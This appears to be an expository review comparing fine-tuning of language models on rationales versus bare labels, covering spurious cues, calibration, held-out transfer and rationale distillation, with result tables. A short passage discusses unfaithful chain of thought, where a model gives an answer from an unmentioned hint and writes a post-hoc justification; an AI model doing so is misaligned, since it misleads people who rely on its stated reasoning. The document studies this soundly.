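# Training language models on reasons or on bare answers, and how each generalizes

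## What is being compared, and why reasons might help

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a task or a way of behaving. The simplest examples contain only an input and a bare label, which is the correct answer or action with no explanation. An example can also include a rationale, which is text that gives reasons for the answer. Researchers have compared the two kinds of example in question sets with written explanations, in small models trained on a larger model's text, in maze solvers, in training on written feedback and critiques, and in the safety training of commercial models.

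Much of the hope for rationales comes from human learning. Hase and Bansal (2021) observe in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that people seldom learn a task from marks alone, because somebody usually tells them why an attempt was wrong. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) cite psychological work in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* in which explanations direct people to the causes that will matter again in other situations. It is less obvious whether anything similar holds for a network that learns by predicting tokens. That depends on where the reasons appear in the training text and which tokens count toward the training objective.

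### One question, five kinds of training example

A convenient example is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, and contradiction if it is definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a large dataset for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". One hypothesis, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", is labeled contradiction. A trainer could turn this pair into any of the following.

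| Kind of example | What the model receives | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | The two sentences | Contradiction. |
| Rationale-first | The two sentences | The woman is selling the sticks, and selling means taking money. Contradiction. |
| Rationale-after | The two sentences | Contradiction. The woman is selling the sticks, and selling means taking money. |
| Language feedback | The two sentences, the wrong answer "neutral", and the comment "This overlooks what selling involves" | Contradiction. |
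| Critique | The two sentences and the answer "neutral" | The answer is wrong. Someone who sells sticks takes money for them. |

Language feedback is a written comment on what is wrong with an output, given in place of a score. A critique is a written assessment of a given answer. In the table, critiques are text the model learns to write, though trainers also use them as inputs. Hase and Bansal classify explanations by this kind of use, as targets, inputs or priors (a prior constrains which models the training will favor). They warn that free-form explanations used as inputs tend to reveal the label, so a model that receives one may only be copying the answer from it.

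When the desired output is a behavior, such as declining a harmful request, demonstrations take the place of labels. A demonstration is a training example that shows the behavior. Like labels, demonstrations can come with or without reasons.

Hase and Bansal define an explanation as whatever a person would write when asked why an input has its label. Lampinen and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the text to connect the situation, the learner's behavior and the structure of the task. "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" meets that definition. A remark that the oven is silver, even if true, would meet it only if color mattered to the task.

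Rationales may come from people or from another model. When a model writes them, it is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. The teacher is often given the correct label first, so its rationale argues for a known conclusion. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) produced rationales this way in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, and Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* for a classifier that sorts safe prompts from unsafe ones.

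### What the model pays for each token

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a number called the loss. Each token of the target text contributes −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to that token after reading everything before it. A token the model was sure of costs almost nothing, and a token with probability one half costs 0.69 (in natural logarithms). Write x for the input, y for the label and r for the rationale, and read the vertical bar as "given". The losses are then:

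- bare label: −log p(y|x)
- rationale-first: −log p(r|x) − log p(y|x,r)
- rationale-after: −log p(y|x) − log p(r|x,y)

The rationale-after loss is the bare-label loss plus a term for the reason. At test time the model writes its label before the reason, so the reason can affect the label only during training, as Alderete and colleagues note. It can do so only by changing weights that both terms share.

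The loss in rationale-first training has no term for p(y|x), the probability of the label given only the input. The model learns to predict the label given a rationale. The teacher provides that rationale during training, but the model writes its own at test time, and a mistake in it may lead to a wrong label. Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and a model fine-tuned on rationale-first examples writes one every time it answers.

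The number of tokens matters as well. With a 1-token label and a 40-token rationale, the label carries 1/41 of an evenly weighted loss, or about 2.4 percent. Real cases are not far from this: the targets in Alderete and colleagues' classifier grow from 2 scored tokens to 37 on average once a one-sentence reason follows the verdict. Shi and colleagues warn that under the usual averaging over all tokens, long rationales overwhelm the labels, and the overall loss can look low while the model has hardly learned the labels at all. Their remedy is to average the label tokens and the rationale tokens separately and add the two results. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) does much the same with an adjustable weight λ:

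loss = (1 − λ) × (mean over reasoning tokens) + λ × (mean over answer tokens)

At λ = 0.5, the value used there, the single label token in the example above would carry half the loss and each rationale token 1/80. So when a model trained on rationales does worse than one trained on bare labels, the cause may be too little weight on the labels rather than the reasons themselves. A comparison can also be biased in favor of rationales, because with the same number of examples, the model trained on them here learns from 41 times as many tokens.

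### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a model is trained to classify 100 sentence pairs as contradictions or non-contradictions. Fifty pairs are contradictions, and their hypotheses all contain the word "not". The other fifty hypotheses never contain it. One rule that fits all 100 labels is to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears in the hypothesis. Another is to answer "contradiction" whenever the two sentences cannot both be true. A model that has learned either rule can bring the bare-label loss close to zero, so the labels cannot be used to determine which rule it has learned.

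New pairs can distinguish the meaning rule from the word rule. Take the premise "The man is asleep". The hypothesis "The man is awake" contradicts it without using "not", so the word rule misses the contradiction. The hypothesis "The man is not awake" follows from the premise, but the word rule labels it a contradiction. On a test made up of such pairs, the meaning rule scores 100 percent and the word rule zero. The word "not" is a spurious cue here, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right.

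*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Which predictor it returns may depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and also on the network's built-in biases, since networks learn some features more easily than others.

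An in-distribution test uses held-out cases from the same source as the training cases. Another twenty pairs by the same writers would be such a test, and both rules would get all twenty right. An out-of-distribution test uses cases from a source that differs in kind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that passes the in-distribution test and fails the out-of-distribution one, where the intended rule passes both. The definition doesn't specify how the sources must differ, but to separate the two rules, the test needs cases where the cue no longer predicts the label. Pairs about ships instead of people would be out-of-distribution by topic, but if their writers had the same habit of contradicting with "not", the two rules would still score the same.

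Real data are messier than the example. According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), a negation in SNLI occurs with the contradiction label 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Some phrases predict the label much more reliably. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counts 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in the SNLI training set, all in contradictions.

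D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from a harder case, in which the cue holds information that the model cannot get elsewhere. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relies on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The predictor with the best in-distribution score has to use the ink, so a model that ignored it would lose points on the ordinary test. With the 100 sentence pairs, a model can switch from the word rule to the meaning rule without losing points. In-distribution scores are therefore a poor guide to whether reasons have worked. A rationale that stopped a model from relying on the cue would leave the score unchanged for the sentence pairs and might lower it for the skin-cancer classifier.

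### How a rationale could tip the choice, and how it could fail to

The rationale in the table is that selling means taking money. The word "not" hardly helps the network predict this rationale. To give it a high probability, the network has to relate the premise to the hypothesis, and once it has features that do this, it can also use them to predict the label. The meaning rule would then be the easier one to learn.

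*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) turns this intuition into a measure. Each rule produces an answer and a reasoning text. The information one training example provides for telling two rules apart is the negative logarithm of the probability that they give the same answer and the same text on a random input. If a wrong rule's labels differ from the right one's on 1 percent of inputs, it fits m labeled examples with probability 0.99^m, and it takes about 690 examples to bring that below one in a thousand. If the reasoning texts differ on half of all inputs, ten examples that include them are enough. The word rule and the meaning rule give the same labels on everything in the training source, so no number of bare labels from that source would separate them, but the texts still could.

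All this assumes that each rule comes with its own reasoning text. Altabaa and colleagues analyze the opposite extreme, where any way of writing reasons can go with any way of choosing answers. In that case, the reasoning text adds nothing. They also show that it can do harm if the model can fit the answers but not the text.

A large network is flexible enough for such a mismatch. A model trained on rationale-after examples could choose "contradiction" because it found "not", and then write the sentence about selling. A model trained on rationale-first examples could write that sentence and then still take its label from the word "not" in the input. In both cases, the training loss can fall as low as it would for a model that uses the meaning rule throughout. Hase and Bansal say it would be "surprising and possibly concerning" if a model learned to write coherent explanations while its answers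 stayed the same.

Such a model writes a post-hoc justification, an explanation that reads well but did not produce the answer or behavior it explains. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a faithful explanation needs. The answer has to depend on the steps, so that negating one can change the answer, and the steps must include every important cause. In the paper's example, a model adds up the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13, after reading a false hint that the sum is 32. If it reports 32 and never mentions the hint, its working is not the reason for its answer.

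With rationale-after text, editing the reason tests nothing, because the label has already been written. The investigator has to edit the input instead, for instance by removing "not" while keeping the meaning, and see whether the label changes. A reason that comes after the label can still be true, and may name exactly the feature that led to the choice.

### Four explanations for a better score, and their controls

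A model trained on rationales may score better because it does more computation, with the reasons themselves contributing little. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, sends each token through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) argues that this limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence, and that writing T intermediate tokens raises the limit to T. A model that writes its rationale first may therefore do well because it can compute more before answering. Placing the rationale after the label controls for this, because the model answers before writing the extra tokens. Any remaining gain must have come from training.

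Reasons might also help by providing a richer training signal. The 40 tokens of the rationale identify the facts that bear on the question, while a bare label gives only the verdict. To isolate this effect, a trainer can mask the answers, which means leaving their tokens out of the summed loss. Trainers routinely mask the question; *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (2024), for example, computes the loss only on the rationale and the answer. If the answer is masked too, only the term for r remains, so any improvement in the answers has to come from learning the reasons. This control is compromised if the rationale itself states the verdict, as rationales often do.

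Adding rationales also has side effects. They make the targets longer and change their format. They may also come from a teacher that writes better than the student, or from a cleaning process that removed examples with wrong labels. Filler text, such as a row of dots or one fixed sentence, can match the length of a rationale without its content. If the filler comes before the label, it still gives the model extra steps of computation, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that large models do carry out multi-step reasoning over meaningless tokens, so it isn't a neutral control. Filler after the label tests only the effect of length, and does so imperfectly, because a fixed sentence adds almost no loss once the model has memorized it, while a real rationale continues to add loss. Controlling for the quality of the writer requires text by the same teacher in both training sets, which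 filler doesn't provide.

The remaining possibility, and the one that matters most for behavior in new situations, is that the reasons led the model to learn one rule rather than another that fit the same labels. The usual control is to shuffle the words of each rationale, which keeps its vocabulary and length but destroys the argument. If a gain remains after shuffling, it came from the words rather than the argument. A gentler version leaves the sentences intact but attaches each rationale to a different example. Alderete and colleagues distinguish two forms of this. Swapping rationales among examples with the same label removes only what is specific to the case, while swapping among all examples also removes the agreement between reason and label. Lampinen and colleagues built the most direct test, for agents rewarded for picking the odd object out of a group. During training, the right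 object is unique in color, shape and texture at once. All agents are rewarded in the same way, but some get explanations that name the color, others the shape, and others the texture. In the test, a different object is unique in each respect, so the agent's pick shows which rule it has learned.

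## Question sets with written explanations

Comparing reasons with bare labels on a large scale requires a question set in which every answer has an explanation. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built one, *e-SNLI*, by paying 6,325 crowd workers to explain the labels of SNLI, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. For example, one pair has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and a hypothesis in which the adult walks away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

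Some workers filled in a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers collected new explanations for the 11 percent of the dataset that matched a template. In their final count, they still found an error rate of 9.6 percent overall and 19.6 percent for entailment pairs, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

A second collection, CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), followed in 2019. It adds free-text explanations and highlighted words to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. One question asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, and the choices include a shirt pocket, an inkwell and a blotter. A useful explanation would supply the missing fact that blotting paper absorbs liquids well. A language model trained on the human explanations wrote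 new ones, which were then used to help answer the questions. This raised the best previous result by 10 percent. The answering model also received these explanations at test time, so the gain may have come from the facts in them and not from any change in what the model had learned.

The first results on e-SNLI are dated because they came from a recurrent network, built before fine-tuning large pretrained models became standard. Trained on labels alone, the network reached 84.01 percent on SNLI's test set. Trained with an explanation after each label, it reached 83.96 percent, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Camburu and colleagues also tried the reverse order, in which one network wrote the explanation and a second chose the label from that text alone. Accuracy fell to between 81.6 and 81.7 percent. Given explanations written by people, the second network was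 right 96.8 percent of the time, so most of the errors must have come from the first network's explanations.

In another of their experiments, a network that received only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right, presumably from spurious cue words that give the label away, but only about 7 of 100 explanations. This supports the idea that cue words are of little use for predicting a rationale. It doesn't show whether a model trained on rationales relies less on those words for its *label*, and neither do two nearly equal scores on the ordinary test.

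### Do explanations reduce reliance on spurious cues?

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained more than 700 models for *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They used two sizes of each of three pretrained families, BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). The training data were 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs for natural language inference, with rationales from e-SNLI, and 1,000 to 7,598 CommonsenseQA questions, with rationales from ECQA, a later set of human explanations. The baseline models were trained on bare labels. The others were trained on every example twice, once with the bare label and once with the label followed by a rationale. An early trial without the bare-label copies had produced worse results.

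Four of their tests for natural language inference contain pairs on which cues fail:

- HANS consists of pairs built from templates to catch models that rely on surface features. In SNLI, a hypothesis is entailed far more often than chance when at least 80 percent of its words also appear in the premise, and this was the strongest cue that Ross and colleagues found. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" share every word, yet neither entails the other.
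- CAD consists of pairs that people edited so that the correct label changed.
- One hard subset of SNLI's own test set holds the pairs that a classifier with access only to the hypothesis gets wrong.
- A second hard subset holds 333 pairs in which a cue appears with a different label from its usual one. Here a cue is any feature whose link with a label is more than two standard deviations from chance. For a word that occurs in 90 pairs, with three equally common labels, that means going with one label at least 39 times instead of the expected 30. SNLI's training set has 3,496 such cues and CommonsenseQA's has 43.

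The exact figures are for 1,000 training examples. Each cell below gives the bare-label model's accuracy and, in brackets, the change in percentage points when rationales were added.

| Model | Ordinary test | CAD | HANS | Hypothesis-only classifier fails | Cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.37 (+0.21) | 57.85 (+1.04) | 51.30 (+0.96) | 59.80 (−0.18) | 56.86 (+1.41) |
| GPT2-medium | 66.39 (+1.12) | 48.84 (+0.80) | 52.66 (+1.42) | 48.70 (+0.59) | 47.59 (+3.61) |
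| BART-large | 84.62 (+1.05) | 71.20 (+1.75) | 50.18 (+0.44) | 73.68 (+1.56) | 73.82 (+2.04) |
| T5-large | 84.03 (+0.26) | 71.08 (+0.62) | 51.54 (−1.13) | 74.26 (−0.10) | 75.45 (−0.42) |

BART-large has the most convincing results, with every gain more than twice its standard error. The gains are still small, since 2 points on 333 pairs is about seven pairs. GPT2-medium's gain of 3.61 points is less certain because its standard error is 2.16. On HANS, every model scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so none had learned much that this test could detect. BART-large lost accuracy on both hard subsets when the rationales came from other examples, so its gains depended on the explanation fitting the pair.

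With more training data, however, rationales lowered accuracy on the two hard subsets and widened the gap between pairs where the cue helps and pairs where it misleads, for nearly every model except BART-large. They also made BART-base worse on HANS. Rationales hurt both T5 models on HANS at every amount of data, but with 5,000 or more examples they narrowed T5-large's gap between easy and hard pairs. Within a family, the larger model usually gained more from rationales or lost less.

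On CommonsenseQA, the larger BART and GPT-2 models generally improved with rationales, but the other four tended to rely more on cues when trained on all 7,598 questions. Most of the gains on hard questions were about as large as their standard errors. Ross and colleagues suggest that rationales may matter less on this dataset because it has so few cues to avoid.

ECQA also let researchers vary the rationale while keeping the question and label fixed. One question asks where you would get a dog if you do not have one, and the answer is a pet store. A positive rationale explains that pet stores sell animals. A negative rationale explains why the other choices are wrong, for instance that a rug is a floor covering. A third type combines the two. With 1,000 examples, positive rationales raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points from 48.3 percent, while negative rationales lowered it by 4.1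 points and combined rationales lowered it by 2.3.

Ross and colleagues conclude that content matters and length does not, because the losses remained after they cut the longer rationales to 96 tokens. That control is weak because negative rationales average 60 tokens and positive ones 29. A 96-token limit doesn't shorten the average negative rationale, which is still about twice as long as the average positive one. The ranking also doesn't hold for every model, since GPT2-medium gained slightly more from combined rationales than from positive ones.

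### Why more data could reverse the effect

Ross and colleagues do not establish why rationales hurt when data are plentiful. In a set of 1,000 pairs, a given cue may have few exceptions or none, so a rationale can identify the relevant fact when the labels can't. In a set of 100,000 pairs, the labels alone include many exceptions to each cue, so rationales have less to add and their benefit should shrink toward zero. This explains part of the change, but the harm must have another cause.

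Writing rationales and predicting labels may compete for the network's capacity. A small network that uses much of its capacity on rationales may learn a cruder rule for the label, and the crudest rules available are the cues. This would explain why training on rationales hurt BART-base but not BART-large. It would also explain why the early trial without bare-label copies went badly, which Ross and colleagues suspected was due to overfitting on the rationales.

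The rationales may also contain cues. "Sleeping" is one of the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI, and a natural explanation for a pair containing it is that nobody can sleep and play football at the same time. If thousands of rationales follow that pattern, the word "sleeping" helps the model predict the explanation as well as the label, and training strengthens the model's response to it. Nobody has tested this on e-SNLI. If it happens, the hypothesis-only result from 2018 would be too reassuring, because a cue can make many of an explanation's tokens easier to predict even when it is hard to get the whole explanation right from that cue.

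### Accuracy and calibration when the reason comes first

All of Ross and colleagues' models wrote the label before the rationale. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, studied the reverse order on 18 datasets, ranging from school mathematics to sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they had GPT-3.5 solve training questions step by step and assembled 20,000 examples from the solutions that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on these questions twice, once with the answers alone and once with the rationale before the answer.

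Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets, and by 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It also rose on two sets of science exam questions, but it fell on 11 of the 18 datasets, for example by 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The pattern held when Zhu and colleagues changed the model, the teacher or the prompts. In general, the lower a model's accuracy after training on bare answers, the more it gained from rationales. Some of that relation is unavoidable, because a model that already gets 95 percent right has little room to improve.

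Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales in three non-mathematical datasets with equally long runs of meaningless tokens. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of training on bare answers, so the content of the rationales had caused the losses. They also examined 100 questions that the model trained on rationales got wrong and the model trained on bare answers got right. In 75 of them, the written reasoning was illogical or missed the point. For example, the model classified a news item about the computer company Sun Microsystems postponing a conference as business because it concerned a company's decisions, but the correct label was science and technology. The answer contradicted the reasoning before it in only 2 cases, so the models did follow their rationales, and this led them to wrong answers.

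Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. They sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one as the model's answer, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

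ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 45 answers in the first group are correct, accuracy is 0.75, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If 24 in the second group are correct, accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The expected calibration error weights each gap by the group's share of the questions, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

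On the five datasets where calibration improved most, four of them mathematical, training on bare answers raised the average calibration error for direct answers from 0.122 to 0.506, making the model badly overconfident. Training on rationales lowered the error for answers given after a rationale from 0.105 to 0.059. Zhu and colleagues suggest that once a model predicts the right label, training can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, and that a long rationale provides other text for the model to learn.

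Across the 18 datasets, the changes in accuracy and in calibration have a correlation of 0.97. Much of this may be arithmetic. A model that gives the same answer in all ten samples has a confidence of 1 on every question, so its calibration error equals its error rate, and any gain in accuracy lowers its calibration error by the same amount. The calibration results are useful for deciding when to trust a model, but they don't show whether it has learned a better rule.

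Shi and colleagues directly compare the two orders on tasks that involve more reading than calculation. Their collection has 252,507 rationales for 34 Chinese datasets in 11 types of task, including reading comprehension and stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something). They fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models of several sizes on one type of task at a time and tested them on the same type. The fourth method in the table is their separately averaged loss, which treats the label and the rationale as separate targets for the same input. The scores are averages over five types of task.

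| Training | Written at test time | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | Label | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Rationale-after | Label | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Rationale-first | Rationale, then label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Separate targets | Label | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Both ordinary ways of adding rationales do worse than bare labels at every model size. Only the method that protects the label's share of the loss does better, which fits the idea that rationales and labels compete during training. Shi and colleagues also took the models trained on separate targets and asked them to write a rationale before the label. With the weights unchanged, this lowered the average by 11.5 points for the smallest model, 7.0 for the middle one and 3.7 for the largest. So writing a rationale can lower accuracy on these tasks, whatever the model learned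 from rationales in training. Most of the errors they inspected were misreadings. A written analysis tends to go through the whole text where one key phrase would do, and every extra sentence is another chance to misread something.

### New datasets and held-out tasks

Zhu and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues in the comparison above, tested each model on data like its training data. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested transfer much more widely in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B to write a label followed by an explanation, using either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking set with explanations by GPT-3. They then tested the models on 19 other datasets: nine for natural language inference, six for fact-checking, and four for detecting false statements in machine-written summaries. In all, they trained 704 models, on anything from one example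 per label to the full training set.

The training source made a large difference. With 128 examples per label, OLMo averaged an F1 score of 55.7 on the 19 datasets when trained on e-SNLI and 63.2 when trained on e-FEVER. (F1 combines how many cases of a label the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label, and Yang and colleagues average it over the labels.) Even on SNLI's own test set, the e-FEVER model scored 84.6, close to the e-SNLI model's 86.0, while the e-SNLI model scored only 61.9 on e-FEVER. The two sources differ in subject, length and who wrote the explanations, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of better reasons. e-FEVER's explanations scored worse on an automatic measure of quality, and its harder and more varied labeled examples may have mattered more.

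T5 did about as well on the new datasets with a few training examples per label as with the full training set, and OLMo's explanations became much worse after training on all of e-SNLI. In one test pair, the premise describes Guns N' Roses as an American hard rock band from Los Angeles, and the hypothesis repeats the description without the city. OLMo correctly answered entailment, but its explanation was "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard," so its label didn't depend on being able to explain it.

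Yang and colleagues did not train any models on the same examples without explanations, so their experiments show how well models trained with explanations perform on unfamiliar data, but not whether the explanations helped.

Shi and colleagues did include that comparison. They trained each model on 10 of the 11 task types and tested it on the one left out. One model learned from labels alone, and the other learned from labels and rationales as separate targets. Both wrote only the label at test time, so any advantage had to come from training. The table averages the scores on four held-out types.

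| Model size | Before fine-tuning | Bare labels | Labels and rationales | Gain from rationales, by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 0.6 to 14.2 points |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 2.5 to 6.5 points |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 0.5 to 2.4 points |

Rationales helped in all twelve comparisons. This is the clearest evidence from these question sets that training on reasons can improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. But each score comes from a single training run, so the smallest gains are hard to trust. The tasks also overlap, so when reading comprehension was held out, the training set still contained a type called reading comprehension with common sense. Finally, no condition used mismatched or meaningless rationales, so the gain could come from extra training on fluent text about the inputs, or from the teacher's knowledge, rather than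 from the reasons themselves.

Shi and colleagues emphasize that their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on rationales, beat a 72-billion-parameter model on two of the held-out types. But the larger model had received none of this fine-tuning, and on one of those types, reading comprehension, the smaller model also beat it when trained on bare labels (80.8 against 80.0).

### What accounts for the mixed results

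Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are separated by whether the model writes its rationale before answering. When it does, the effect depends largely on the type of task. A mathematical word problem takes several steps, and a model trained on bare answers has to produce the result without writing any of them down. Deciding whether two questions mean the same thing takes little working, so a written analysis mostly adds opportunities for error. The 40-point gains in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that models learn better rules from reasons. Zhu and colleagues used meaningless tokens only on datasets outside mathematics, so their results don't show how much of those gains came from the extra computation.

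When the model answers before giving its rationale, the amount of training data for the test task seems to matter most. Ross and colleagues found the clearest gains from rationales with 1,000 examples, and rationales also helped in Shi and colleagues' held-out tests, where the model had no examples of the test task. With tens of thousands of examples of the same task, rationale-after training hurt performance in both studies. Plausibly, rationales provide information about a task that enough labels would also provide, but they take up training capacity. That would make them useful when labels for the task are scarce. The separate-loss method reduces how much capacity they take up, which may be why it performed better even on familiar tasks.

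Ross and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from explanations, while Shi and colleagues found that the gain on held-out tasks shrank from about 8 points to 1 as models grew. But the two studies tested ranges of model size that barely overlap. The largest model in the Ross study has 774 million parameters, only slightly more than the smallest in the Shi study. A very small model may have trouble learning labels and explanations together, and a much larger one may already have learned most of what the explanations contain. If so, models of intermediate size would benefit most, though no single study has tested the whole range with one method.

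The effect of the rationales' source is the hardest to judge, because none of these studies compares human and machine rationales for the same examples. Crowd workers wrote e-SNLI's one-sentence explanations, which contain known errors. Shi and colleagues' teacher was given the correct label before it wrote, while Zhu and colleagues' teacher had to produce the answer itself. The ECQA comparison comes closest to a clean test. It kept the questions and labels the same, and BART-large did better with an explanation of the right answer and worse with an explanation of the wrong ones.

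### Training a model to depend on its rationale

None of the training objectives in these experiments requires the label to depend on the reason. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) adds such a requirement. A 20-billion-parameter model with fixed weights writes a rationale supporting each answer choice. A much smaller model, T5-base, reads the question and the rationales and scores the choices. During training, the researchers sometimes hide the rationale or replace 30 percent of its tokens with random ones, and train the small model to be less confident in those cases. For example, with five choices and a smoothing factor of 0.2, the target for the correct choice drops from 1 to 0.84, and each wrong choice gets 0.04. A model that ignores the rationale and relies on a cue in the question would be equally confident either way, so its loss would be higher.

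Wang and colleagues tested transfer by training on one commonsense question set and testing on another, in five combinations. T5-base averaged 35.3 percent without rationales, 35.7 percent when it read rationales without the added requirement, and 37.7 percent with the requirement. Versions of T5-base trained to write their own rationales did worse than the one without any, averaging 30.8 percent when the rationale came before the answer and 31.9 percent when it came after. Part of PINTO's advantage comes from using a model about ninety times larger during the test, but the version that scored 35.7 percent used one too.

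Even so, PINTO's answers depend modestly on the rationales. When Wang and colleagues gave it rationales written for a different question, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 2.6 points from 61.7, compared with 0.9 for the version without the requirement. The small model could still answer most questions correctly without a relevant rationale.

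## Small models trained on a larger model's rationales

PINTO needs its large model every time it answers a question. Rationale distillation needs a large model only once, to write training data for a small one. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. A researcher writes about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer.
2. The teacher receives these examples followed by a new question, and continues the pattern with a rationale and an answer.
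3. The student trains on the questions, answers and rationales.
4. The student answers new questions without the teacher.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this method in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* They used PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher and T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters as the students. In one sample question, someone has 16 square feet of carpet and needs to know how much more would cover a room of 11 by 15 feet. The rationale includes the formula that area is length times width, which a student might otherwise need many examples to infer.

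The student learns two tasks from each question. One prefix on the input tells it to write the label, and another tells it to write the rationale. In the notation used earlier, the loss is:

−log p(y|x) − λ log p(r|x)

Here λ sets the weight of the rationale. In training, the student predicts the label and the rationale separately, each from the question alone. At test time it writes only the label. Shi and colleagues use separate targets in much the same way.

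The accuracies below are for the 220-million-parameter student, trained on the full datasets. ANLI is a harder natural language inference dataset, and SVAMP is a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale-first, in one target | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate targets, 20-billion-parameter teacher | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |
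| Separate targets, 540-billion-parameter teacher | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Separate targets also reduced the amount of data the student needed. With 12.5 percent of e-SNLI, it beat a student trained on all the labels. On ANLI, CommonsenseQA and SVAMP, it needed 25, 75 and 80 percent of the data to do so. Extra data raised accuracy very little on e-SNLI, so the saving there is less impressive than it sounds. Even with the full dataset, the two students differ by only 1.1 points.

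The reduction in model size needs similar caution. On ANLI, a student with 770 million parameters, trained on 80 percent of the training set, beat PaLM, which is about 700 times larger. But PaLM was given only worked examples in its prompt, while the student was trained specifically for the task.

The larger teacher's rationales helped more, so something about their quality mattered. Hsieh and colleagues credit the task knowledge in the rationales. Testing that would have required damaging the rationales and checking whether they still helped as much.

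### Moving, scrambling and masking the rationale

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) ran such tests in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. Their teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B (the largest, at about 2 billion parameters). The questions came from CommonsenseQA (five choices per question), OpenbookQA (elementary science, four choices) and QuaRel (how things compare, two choices). For a QuaRel question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the teacher wrote that bodybuilders are typically stronger, which could help them throw faster.

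These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA, in percent:

| Training target | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale-first | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Rationale-after | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

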